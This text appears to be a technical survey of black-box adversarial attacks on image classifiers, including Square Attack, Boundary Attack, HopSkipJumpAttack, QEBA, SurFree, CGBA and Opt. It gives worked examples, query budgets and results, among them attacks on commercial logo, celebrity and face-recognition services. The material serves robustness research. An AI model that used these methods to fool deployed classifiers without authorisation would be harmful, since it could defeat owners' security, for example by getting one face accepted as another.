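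An s × s filter fits entirely inside a rectangle of a × b pixels in (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) positions. If the rectangle has 36 pixels, a 3 × 3 filter has 16 such positions in a 6 × 6 square, 14 in a 4 × 9 rectangle, 10 in a 3 × 12 strip and none in a 2 × 18 strip. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the shape closest to a square always has the most positions.

The proof covers only the first layer and the largest response a filter could give there. A filter whose weights add up to zero gives no response to the inside of a square of one colour. The attack also succeeded on every image against three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels and so fit the argument less well. The mean number of queries ranged from 48 to 86.

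The argument for using one sign per colour channel is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, as Ilyas and colleagues found. If the gradient is the same across a 10 × 10 square, using one sign makes all 100 changes push the margin in the same direction. With independent random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the signs typically add up to about 8 in size, rather than 100.

### The convergence result and its gap

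Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a random search of this kind converges. If the objective is smooth and the step size shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, the smallest expected gradient length along the way also shrinks as 1/√T. The search thus approaches a critical point, a place where the gradient is zero. One of the conditions is that the random update δ must on average have some component along every possible direction v:

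average of |δ · v| ≥ k · η · ‖v‖₂

where η is the step size and k is a positive constant.

Square Attack's own sampling rule breaks this condition. Let v alternate between +1 and −1 like the colours of a chessboard, and let the squares be 2 × 2. A square of one colour then covers two pixels of each sign, which cancel, so no update has any component along v. (The paper prints v as (−1)ᵏˡ for row k and column l, which does not cancel; the chessboard is (−1)ᵏ⁺ˡ.)

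The condition does hold for a variant that draws a separate random sign for every pixel value in the square, so the theorem covers that variant but not the attack people use. The theorem also ignores the perturbation bound and the clipping, and it excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, which is not smooth. A critical point of the margin is also not necessarily an adversarial example.

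### What each choice contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the parts of the ℓ∞ attack separately on a normally trained ResNet-50, with 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Every version succeeded on every image, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Changed region | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
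| scattered pixels | every pixel value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | every pixel value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | independent random values | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
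| square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The square shape made the largest difference. Using one sign per channel instead of independent signs reduced the mean number of queries only slightly with scattered pixels (401 to 339) but halved it with squares (153 to 73). This fits the gradient argument, because only neighbouring pixels share a similar gradient. The variant with the convergence proof (third row) needs about twice as many queries as the final attack.

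Starting from stripes cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11 but the mean only from 91 to 73, so the stripes help most on images that are easy to attack. Under ℓ2, the choice of starting perturbation hardly mattered.

The initial square size needs little tuning. The attack averaged fewer than 140 queries with any initial size p from 0.0125 to 0.4, which is useful when an attacker can't spare queries to test settings on the target. Across ten random seeds, the mean was 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2.

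The schedule depends on the query limit, however, and the attacker has to choose it in advance. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced the schedule with a small neural network that chooses the size of the squares from the share of queries used and the squares' recent success rate. A second network chooses the colours. They trained both on one CIFAR-10 network whose gradients they could compute, after which the attack needed only scores. It improved the robust accuracy estimates for other CIFAR-10 networks by up to 5.6%, and those for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by up to 20%.

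*Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces Square Attack's squares with regions that follow the content of the image. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares and stripes but replaces the accept-or-reject rule with other optimisers.

### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images, a limit of 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. SignHunter, the closest competing method, divides the image into smaller and smaller blocks and works out the sign of the gradient in each.

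| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Inception v3 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
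| VGG-16 | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the striped start alone fooled the network on at least half the images. The figures for Bandits are better than those Ilyas and colleagues published because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in how the Bandits code selected images. The fix lowered the failure rate on VGG-16 from 8.4% to 2.0%.

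A bound of 0.05 is nearly 13 brightness levels, which is visible. At 4 levels, where the change is imperceptible, Square Attack averaged 652 queries on ResNet-50 and failed on 0.3% of images. On Inception v3 it averaged 1,013 queries and failed on 5.4%.

### Why averages over successes mislead

Like most work on score-based attacks, these tests compute the mean and median over successful attacks only. An attack can therefore improve its mean by failing on the hard images. The ℓ2 results on Inception v3, with a bound of 5, show how large the effect can be:

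| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images on which all three attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, low-frequency version | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |

On the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all defeated, Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA. SimBA appears to need far fewer queries when each attack's mean covers only its own successes, but Square Attack's successes include images where at least one rival failed, and its estimated mean on those is roughly 1,900 to 2,800 queries. If each failure counted as the full 10,000 queries, the overall means would be about 3,970 for SimBA and 1,730 for Square Attack.

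SimBA fails so often here because it does not limit the length of its perturbation, and Andriushchenko and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the perturbation was longer than 5. Once SimBA's perturbation reaches that length, further queries cannot help, and its success rate stops rising. Guo and colleagues reported a success rate of 97.8% for the same version on ResNet-50 without this limit, while Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 87.3% with it.

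The median has a different bias. Guo and colleagues prefer it because a few hard images can use thousands of queries and raise the mean. But the median doesn't measure performance on those images, so a good starting point can lower it without making the rest of the attack stronger. The failure rate, mean and median are therefore most informative together.

### Exposing gradient masking

Square Attack can often get past masking that defeats finite differences, because it moves whole regions by up to 2ε and uses only the sign of the change in the margin. In the two-input model that rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1, flipping an input from +0.15 to −0.15 moves it by 0.3, so the rounded value changes too.

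Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. They attacked it under ℓ2, where gradient masking was known to weaken PGD. They gave each black-box attack 10,000 queries and ran Square Attack once. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | ℓ2 bound 2.0 | ℓ2 bound 2.5 | ℓ2 bound 3.0 |
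|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a bound of 2.5, a tester using PGD with 100 starts would have concluded that the network withstands the attack on more than a third of the images, although adversarial examples exist for nearly all of them. PGD kept improving with more starts, which suggests that its gradients often led it to poor solutions.

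SignHunter did badly even though it is gradient-free. Its ℓ2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, which is 0.089 for a 784-pixel image and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2.5. The network had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel.

Square Attack also exposed gradient masking in clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that train a network with a penalty on its class scores. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, one run of PGD left logit pairing with 62.4% robust accuracy and logit squeezing with 70.6%. One run of Square Attack, using at most 20,000 queries, left them with 6.1% and 2.6%. PGD reached similar levels, 4.1% and 5.0%, only after 10,000 restarts. On ImageNet, a defence that averages the model's output over random points around the image had 76.1% robust accuracy against PGD but 0.4% against Square Attack.

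Square Attack sometimes matches white-box attacks even on networks without obvious gradient masking. Under ℓ∞, it reduced the same MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack at the time. But it needed 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or as many as a million queries per image. AutoAttack includes Square Attack alongside its gradient attacks.

The attack still needs scores that differ between trials. If the two-input model multiplies its scores by 1,000 and returns only probabilities, three of the four corners look the same, so no trial looks better than another until one lands on the fourth. With two inputs that takes a few queries, but an image has far too many corners to search without feedback.

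### Newer architectures and robust models

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the squares and stripes for convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and compare the patches with one another. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares Square Attack with the paper's own attack, RIBA, on the transformer ViT-B/16. RIBA trains a small network on the results of past queries to predict which perturbations will work, and uses its predictions to choose the next ones. The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

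| Network | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack's median query count was three times as high on the transformer as on Inception v3, although its mean was slightly lower. Krone and colleagues conclude that the striped start does not suit transformers. That fits the earlier finding that the stripes mainly help on easy images, but they did not run Square Attack with a different start to check. On the transformer, RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack but a 52% higher mean. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, RIBA had the lower mean, with 2,069 queries to Square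 Attack's 2,779.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, ranks Square Attack first among score-based random search methods. It also reports that most attacks need more queries, or succeed less often, on ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ConvNeXt doesn't compare patches, so the design of the squares can't explain all of the extra difficulty. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) attributes the weakness of label-only attacks against transformers to the fact that these attacks don't treat the image patch by patch.

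Adversarial training affects Square Attack's success far more than architecture does. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) gave the attack 1,000 queries per image at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. It succeeded on 16% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 44% for AutoAttack, which can also use gradients. Against four larger robust networks, two transformers and two ConvNeXt models, Square Attack succeeded on about 9% of images and AutoAttack on 26% to 28%. The transformers were no harder for Square Attack than the ConvNeXt models.

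Square Attack succeeded far more often than any other black-box attack that used ordinary surrogate models or no surrogate. The next best succeeded on 4% of images against the ResNet-50 and under 2% against the larger networks. But with adversarially trained surrogates, the BASES attack succeeded on 12.6% of images against the largest transformer, compared with 8.7% for Square Attack.

### Targeted attacks

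Lowering the margin works poorly when the attacker chooses a target class. The strongest rival class keeps changing during the attack, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that changes made against one rival cancel those made against another. They therefore use the cross-entropy loss of the target class, which depends on all the scores.

On Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and random target classes, this version succeeded on all 1,000 images, using a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. The best competing attack used a mean of 6,662. The earlier NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries on the same network at the same bound.

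Under ℓ2, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of the targeted images even with up to 60,000 queries, compared with 24.5% for Bandits and 25.5% for SimBA. Its mean of 19,794 queries was the lowest of the three, but Bandits averaged 20,489, and Square Attack's extra failures could explain a difference that small.

Yatsura and colleagues' learned schedule also improved targeted attacks, although they had trained it only on untargeted ones. In *BlackboxBench*, the strongest score-based attacks, both targeted and untargeted, combine queries with a surrogate model. MCG ranks first, and Cheng and colleagues' P-RGF is close behind.

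## HopSkipJumpAttack, which uses only the predicted label

Square Attack needs scores that differ from one trial to the next, but a label-only attacker learns from each query only whether the model still classifies the image correctly. The answer is always yes for images close to the original.

The predicted label is useful at the decision boundary, where a small step makes it wrong if the step lowers the margin and right if the step raises it, so each query gives the sign of the margin's slope along one direction. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however little it resembles the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

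### Boundary Attack: trial and rejection

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on ImageNet networks. Their Boundary Attack, from which the Brendel-Bethge attack later grew, starts from random noise that the model puts in a wrong class. For a targeted attack, it starts from an image of the target class. Each round has two moves:

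1. Sideways: take a random step, with a length proportional to the current distance, and adjust it so that the new image is exactly as far from the original as before. Query the model and drop the step if the label is right again.
2. Inwards: move a small fraction of the way towards the original. Query again and keep the new image if the label is still wrong.

Suppose the attack on the two-input model has reached δ = (−0.4, 0), where the margin is −0.2. After the adjustment, a sideways step of 0.1 leads to (−0.388, 0.097) or (−0.388, −0.097). The first has a margin of 0.224, so the attack rejects it. The second has a margin of −0.552. Moving it 10% of the way inwards gives (−0.349, −0.087), which the model still misclassifies, and the distance has fallen from 0.4 to 0.36.

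The attack sets both step sizes based on how often its recent steps succeeded. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways step. It adjusts the inward step in the same way and has converged when that step shrinks to zero.

With enough queries, Boundary Attack finds perturbations about as small as those of white-box attacks. On 250 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, its median perturbation had an ℓ2 length of about 0.12 (converted from the mean squared change per pixel value that Brendel and colleagues report), compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini-Wagner. But Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

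Defensive distillation hardly protected networks against Boundary Attack, because masked gradients do not affect a label-only attack. FGSM failed completely on the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but Boundary Attack succeeded with perturbations about 8% longer than on the ordinary MNIST network and 50% longer than on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognizes brand logos and one that recognizes celebrities. Most of those perturbations were much larger than on ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise, but most of the changed images still looked nearly identical to the originals.

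### One iteration of HopSkipJumpAttack

A rejected trial in Boundary Attack still shows on which side of the boundary a point lies, but the attack throws this information away. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJumpAttack to use every answer. Iteration t works as follows for the ℓ2 norm:

1. Search: use binary search on the line between the current misclassified image and the original to find a point just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
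2. Probe: query the model at 100·√t points around it, in random directions, and combine the answers into one estimated direction.
3. Step: move along that direction by the current distance to the original, divided by √t. If the model classifies the result correctly, halve the step and try again until it doesn't.

The next iteration starts from the new image, and one last binary search ends the attack. For the probing step, let x_b be the boundary point, B the number of probes, h their length and u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1. The basic estimate is

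v = 1/B · Σ φ(x_b + h·uᵢ) · uᵢ

where φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the probe and −1 if it is right. Each direction that leads to a wrong label counts as it is, and each direction that leads to the right label counts in reverse. Their sum points towards lower margins. NES does the same with measured slopes instead of signs. (Chen and colleagues define the margin with the opposite sign, so in their paper the attack climbs the gradient.)

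In the two-input model, suppose the attack starts at δ = (−0.4, 0) and binary search moves δ to the boundary at (−0.333, 0). For simplicity, let the four probes lie along the axes. The table shows what each probe contributes.

| Direction u | Label | φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | right | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | wrong | +1 | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | right | −1 | (0, −1) |
| (0, −1) | wrong | +1 | (0, −1) |

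The contributions add up to (−2, −2), which is the direction (−1, −1). Its cosine with the best direction, (−0.6, −0.8), is 0.99.

The first step has length 0.333 and leads to (−0.569, −0.236). The first input would then be below 0, so clipping changes the perturbation to (−0.5, −0.236). The predicted label is wrong there, so the step doesn't need to be halved. The next binary search shortens the perturbation to (−0.205, −0.096), which has length 0.226. A second iteration with the same four probes reduces the length to 0.212, compared with the smallest possible length of 0.2.

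Chen and colleagues proved that this kind of iteration converges to a point where δ is parallel to the gradient of the margin, as it is at the nearest boundary point. They assumed that the attacker has the true gradient and that the step size shrinks slightly faster than the attack's 1/√t. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the 1/√t rule gave smaller perturbations than fixed step sizes or a 1/t rule.

### The baseline, the probe size and the batch size

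Binary search never stops exactly on the boundary, so more of the probes land on one side than on the other. If all of them returned a wrong label, the basic estimate would be the average of random directions, which is pure noise. HopSkipJumpAttack therefore subtracts the average answer, φ̄, as a baseline:

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ ( φ(x_b + h·uᵢ) − φ̄ ) · uᵢ

If 80 of 100 probes return a wrong label and 20 return the right one, φ̄ is 0.6, so each wrong label gets a weight of 0.4 and each right one a weight of −1.6. Each right label counts four times as much as a wrong one, which gives the two groups equal total influence. Chen and colleagues proved that subtracting the baseline φ̄ reduces the variance of the estimate once the imbalance is large enough, and that the imbalance needed falls as 1/√B.

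The probe length h must shrink as the number of dimensions d grows. A random direction's component along the gradient is typically only about 1/√d, so the slope changes the margin very little, and curvature can outweigh it and reverse the answer. According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, the cosine between the average estimate and the true direction is at least

1 − 9L²h²d² / (8‖∇m‖₂²)

where L limits how fast the gradient changes from place to place. Since h appears only multiplied by d, the guarantee stays the same for larger images only if h is proportional to 1/d. The attack sets h to the current distance from the original divided by d.

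Probes can also be too short. If the binary search ends farther from the boundary than h/√d, the typical distance a probe covers towards the boundary, almost all probes return the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore stop the search when the search interval has shrunk to the current distance times d^(−3/2), which equals h/√d. This takes about 26 halvings for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels.

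For an ImageNet image at a distance of 10 from the original, the probe length h is only about 0.00007, spread over 150,528 values. Rounding to 256 brightness levels would erase such probes, as it would ZOO's, so an attacker needs longer ones for a service that accepts only ordinary image files.

The batch starts at 100 probes and grows with √t, so it reaches 200 at the fourth iteration and 500 at the 25th. The larger batches make the estimates less noisy as the steps become shorter, but they also limit the number of iterations. On ImageNet, the attack completes about five iterations with 1,000 queries and slightly more than 40 with 20,000.

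### Distances after 1,000 to 20,000 queries

The table gives the median ℓ2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured on two residual networks, a 20-layer one for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet.

| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
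| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJumpAttack's advantage is largest at small query budgets. On CIFAR-10, its untargeted perturbations were about a fifth as long as Boundary Attack's after 1,000 queries and about half as long after 20,000. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult. A perturbation of length 10.95, spread evenly, changes every value by about seven brightness levels, and one of length 0.84 by about half a level.

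Chen and colleagues' ImageNet figures come from only 100 images in ten classes, compared with 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) ran HopSkipJumpAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images, also with a ResNet-50, and reported median distances of 1.79 for untargeted attacks and 7.99 for targeted ones after 20,000 queries. The untargeted median is about twice Chen and colleagues' figure, while the targeted one is about a quarter lower than theirs. Absolute distances from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking label-only attacks.

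HopSkipJumpAttack also has an ℓ∞ version, which steps along the sign of the estimated gradient and then limits how much each pixel can change. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, about 70% of its adversarial examples stayed within 8/255 of the original. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate.

### Comparison with white-box attacks

Chen and colleagues compare HopSkipJumpAttack with targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which have a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Targeted HopSkipJumpAttack came close to this with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, they compare a targeted Carlini-Wagner distance of 0.96 with the distance for untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack, which was similar after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. That comparison favours HopSkipJumpAttack, because any wrong class is easier to reach than a chosen one. Targeted HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet was still at 10.95 after 20,000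 queries.

The two kinds of attack performed more similarly on defended MNIST networks. With an ℓ∞ perturbation bound of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded against a distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at the same bound, it succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for the gradient attack BIM. This small gap suggests that the network's robustness was mostly real, not a result of gradient masking.

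Chen and colleagues also attacked a model with no gradients, a random forest that first turns every pixel black or white. With the cut-off at half brightness, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 with 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000 queries.

The attack depends on finding the boundary precisely, and randomness in a defence makes this harder. Against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points near the input, Chen and colleagues had to loosen the binary search's tolerance to 0.01 to make the attack stable. They also point out that a model's owner could limit queries near the boundary, or widen the boundary by answering "unknown" when the model's confidence is low.

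### QEBA: fewer directions to search

Even with the right probe length, the estimated direction is poor when the image is large. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA*, derived the expected cosine between the estimate and the gradient when the probes stay within a subspace of n dimensions:

cos ≈ c · ρ · √(B/n)

Here B is the number of probes, ρ is the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace, and c is a constant between 0.64 and 1. HopSkipJumpAttack searches the full space, so ρ is 1 and n is 150,528. With 100 probes, the cosine is about 0.02. NES, which uses scores, would get about 0.026 from 100 directions, with two queries for each. At the boundary, knowing only the sign of a slope lowers the cosine slightly, and the main difficulty is the number of dimensions.

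A random subspace doesn't help, because ρ shrinks by the same factor as √n. The subspace must contain more of the gradient than chance would give it. Li and colleagues tried three kinds, each with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total:

- QEBA-S draws a small random grid and enlarges it to the size of the image, so that neighbouring pixels change together.
- QEBA-F uses only the low-frequency waves of the discrete cosine transform.
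- QEBA-I computes the gradients of five other networks on many images and keeps the directions in which these gradients vary most.

In the two-input model, one probe in the subspace where both inputs change equally is enough to give the direction (−1, −1). On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found a ρ of 0.5 for a subspace with 9,408 dimensions. They put the resulting cosine at about 0.06, but their formula gives about 0.04, which is twice the value for the full space.

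The table covers targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, tested with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. It gives the share of pairs for which the mean squared change fell below 0.001, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 12.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

With 50 pairs, each pair accounts for two percentage points, so the differences between the three subspaces mean little. Using the gradients of other networks gave no visible improvement over enlarging a small grid.

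Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure. To cope with rounding, they rounded each probe themselves and averaged the remaining differences. On Face++, they tried to get a picture of one person accepted as another. After more than 6,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had hardly reduced the perturbation, while QEBA-F had cut the mean squared change from 0.0168 to 0.0026. This result comes from a single pair of faces, so it shows that the attack can work on a real service but not how often.

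### SurFree: no estimate at all

HopSkipJumpAttack does not move the adversarial image while it estimates the gradient direction, so the image's distance from the original stays the same for 100 queries or more at a time. *SurFree*, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, drops the gradient estimate and uses those queries to try more directions.

Let x_b be a boundary point at distance r from the original, and let w be a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of these two directions, its nearest point to the original is where a perpendicular from the original meets it. The lines from that point to the original and to x_b form a right angle, so the point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to x_b. SurFree therefore searches only this circle. Turning the perturbation by an angle θ along the circle shortens it from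 r to r·cos θ.

In the two-input model, let x_b be (−0.333, 0) and w be (0, −1). The label stays wrong along the circle until θ reaches 53°, where the perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), the smallest that works. One plane is enough here because the model has only two inputs. For an ImageNet image, the label usually stays wrong for only a slight turn in a random plane, so SurFree needs many planes.

For each direction, SurFree first tries a few angles on both sides, starting with the largest. If one of them gives a wrong label, it refines that angle by binary search. If none does, it drops the direction and reduces its largest angle by 2%. Each new direction is perpendicular to up to 100 earlier ones.

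Maho and colleagues compared the attacks on 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18, starting every attack from the same point. They included GeoDA, which also estimates a direction but then searches along it from the original image to find the boundary. The table gives the share of images whose adversarial version was within an ℓ2 distance of 10 of the original.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
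|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

SurFree's advantage disappears with more queries. QEBA had the smaller mean distance from about 3,750 queries on, and at 10,000 queries the means were 2.09 for QEBA and 2.72 for SurFree.

Part of SurFree's early lead comes from its choice of directions. It builds them from waves in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does, and makes them stronger where the image has more detail. These directions gave a mean distance of 10.2 after 1,000 queries, compared with 17.2 when SurFree drew its directions pixel by pixel. With waves that span the whole image, as in GeoDA and QEBA, SurFree led only up to about 800 queries.

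### An older version of the same problem

Maho and colleagues point out that watermarking researchers had already developed these methods. A digital watermark is a mark hidden in an image, and a detector outputs whether the mark is there. An attacker who can only query the detector tries to make it miss the mark while changing the image as little as possible. This is a label-only attack on a two-class classifier.

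Starting in 1997, watermark researchers used binary search to reach the detector's boundary, estimated gradients there and restricted the search to fewer dimensions. According to Maho and colleagues, HopSkipJumpAttack closely resembles the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006. SurFree builds on a 2007 watermark attack that used random directions instead of estimated gradients.

### Combining the circle with an estimate

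Reza and colleagues disputed SurFree's premise that estimating a direction wastes queries. Their attack, CGBA, searches the same half circle but uses the estimated direction instead of a random one to define the plane. On a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, the median ℓ2 distances were as follows:

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | SurFree | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.42 | 8.44 | 6.03 |
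| 5,000 | 3.76 | 2.65 | 1.44 |
| 20,000 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

SurFree and CGBA can be compared more fairly with each other than with HopSkipJumpAttack, because both used low-frequency waves while HopSkipJumpAttack searched the full space. In a separate test on 100 images, which of the two did better depended on the size of the subspace. After 1,000 queries, SurFree had the lower median with 84,672 dimensions (8.93 against 10.49), but CGBA had the lower median with 9,408 dimensions (5.29 against 9.88). When few queries are allowed, estimating a direction is therefore worth the queries it uses only if the subspace is small enough for a few dozen probes to give a useful estimate.

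Reza and colleagues found that the boundary is more curved for targeted attacks, and they built a variant, CGBA-H, that stays closer to the current boundary point. Its median distance after 20,000 queries was 4.03, about half of HopSkipJumpAttack's 7.99. The starting image also matters. Chen and colleagues suspected that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap an attack in a poor solution. Reza and colleagues tried 50 such images instead of one, which took about 110 more queries and cut the starting distance by more than 30, from around 85.

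More recent attacks keep this geometry but search in a different space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs CGBA's search on a compressed version of the image from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. To avoid the blur of rebuilt images, the attack rebuilds both the changed and the unchanged version and adds only their difference to the original image.

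Chen and colleagues proposed combining their attack with a surrogate model. SQBA, an earlier attack listed in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), does this by adding a surrogate's gradients to HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate. CISA, the best label-only attack in *BlackboxBench*, also starts from a surrogate.

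## Ray-search attacks, which look for the direction of the nearest boundary

Ray-search attacks use only the predicted label, as HopSkipJumpAttack and its relatives do, but they search over directions instead of moving an image along the decision boundary. Each direction from the original image has a distance at which the label changes, and the attack looks for the direction with the smallest distance. DDN and FMN solve the same minimum-norm problem with gradients.

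### The distance along a direction

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced this formulation. For a direction θ, let

g(θ) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + r · θ/‖θ‖

In a targeted attack, the model must return the chosen class at that point instead. The two-input model has the margin 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, which gives these ℓ2 distances:

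| Direction θ | Distance g(θ) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | no boundary |
| (−1, 0) | 0.333 |
| (0, −1) | 0.25 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.202 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.2 |

The distance to the boundary usually changes gradually as the direction turns, while the label does not. This can be true even for models built from decision trees, whose scores change in jumps. Cheng and colleagues attacked such a model with fewer than 30,000 queries.

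The attack measures the distance to the boundary along a direction by binary search, which works only if the label changes once within the search interval. For the first direction, the attack therefore moves outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then starts halving the interval. Later directions differ little from earlier ones, so the attack starts from the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points.

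### Opt and Sign-OPT

The 2018 attack, Opt, minimises g with one-sided finite differences, much as score-based attacks minimise the margin. It turns θ slightly towards a random direction u, measures the new distance and computes

ĝ = ( g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ) / β · u

Opt averages 20 such estimates and chooses its step size by trial. With its setting of β = 0.005, turning (−1, 0) towards (0, −1) in the two-input model shortens the distance by only 0.0022. Binary search must locate the boundary more precisely than that, so every estimate takes many queries.

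Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Opt reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 4.71 with about 127,000 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 5.98 with 123,000. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1.94. Cheng and colleagues also proved that if the gradient of g changes smoothly and binary search is precise enough, Opt approaches a direction where that gradient is zero in a number of steps proportional to d, though this direction may be only a local minimum.

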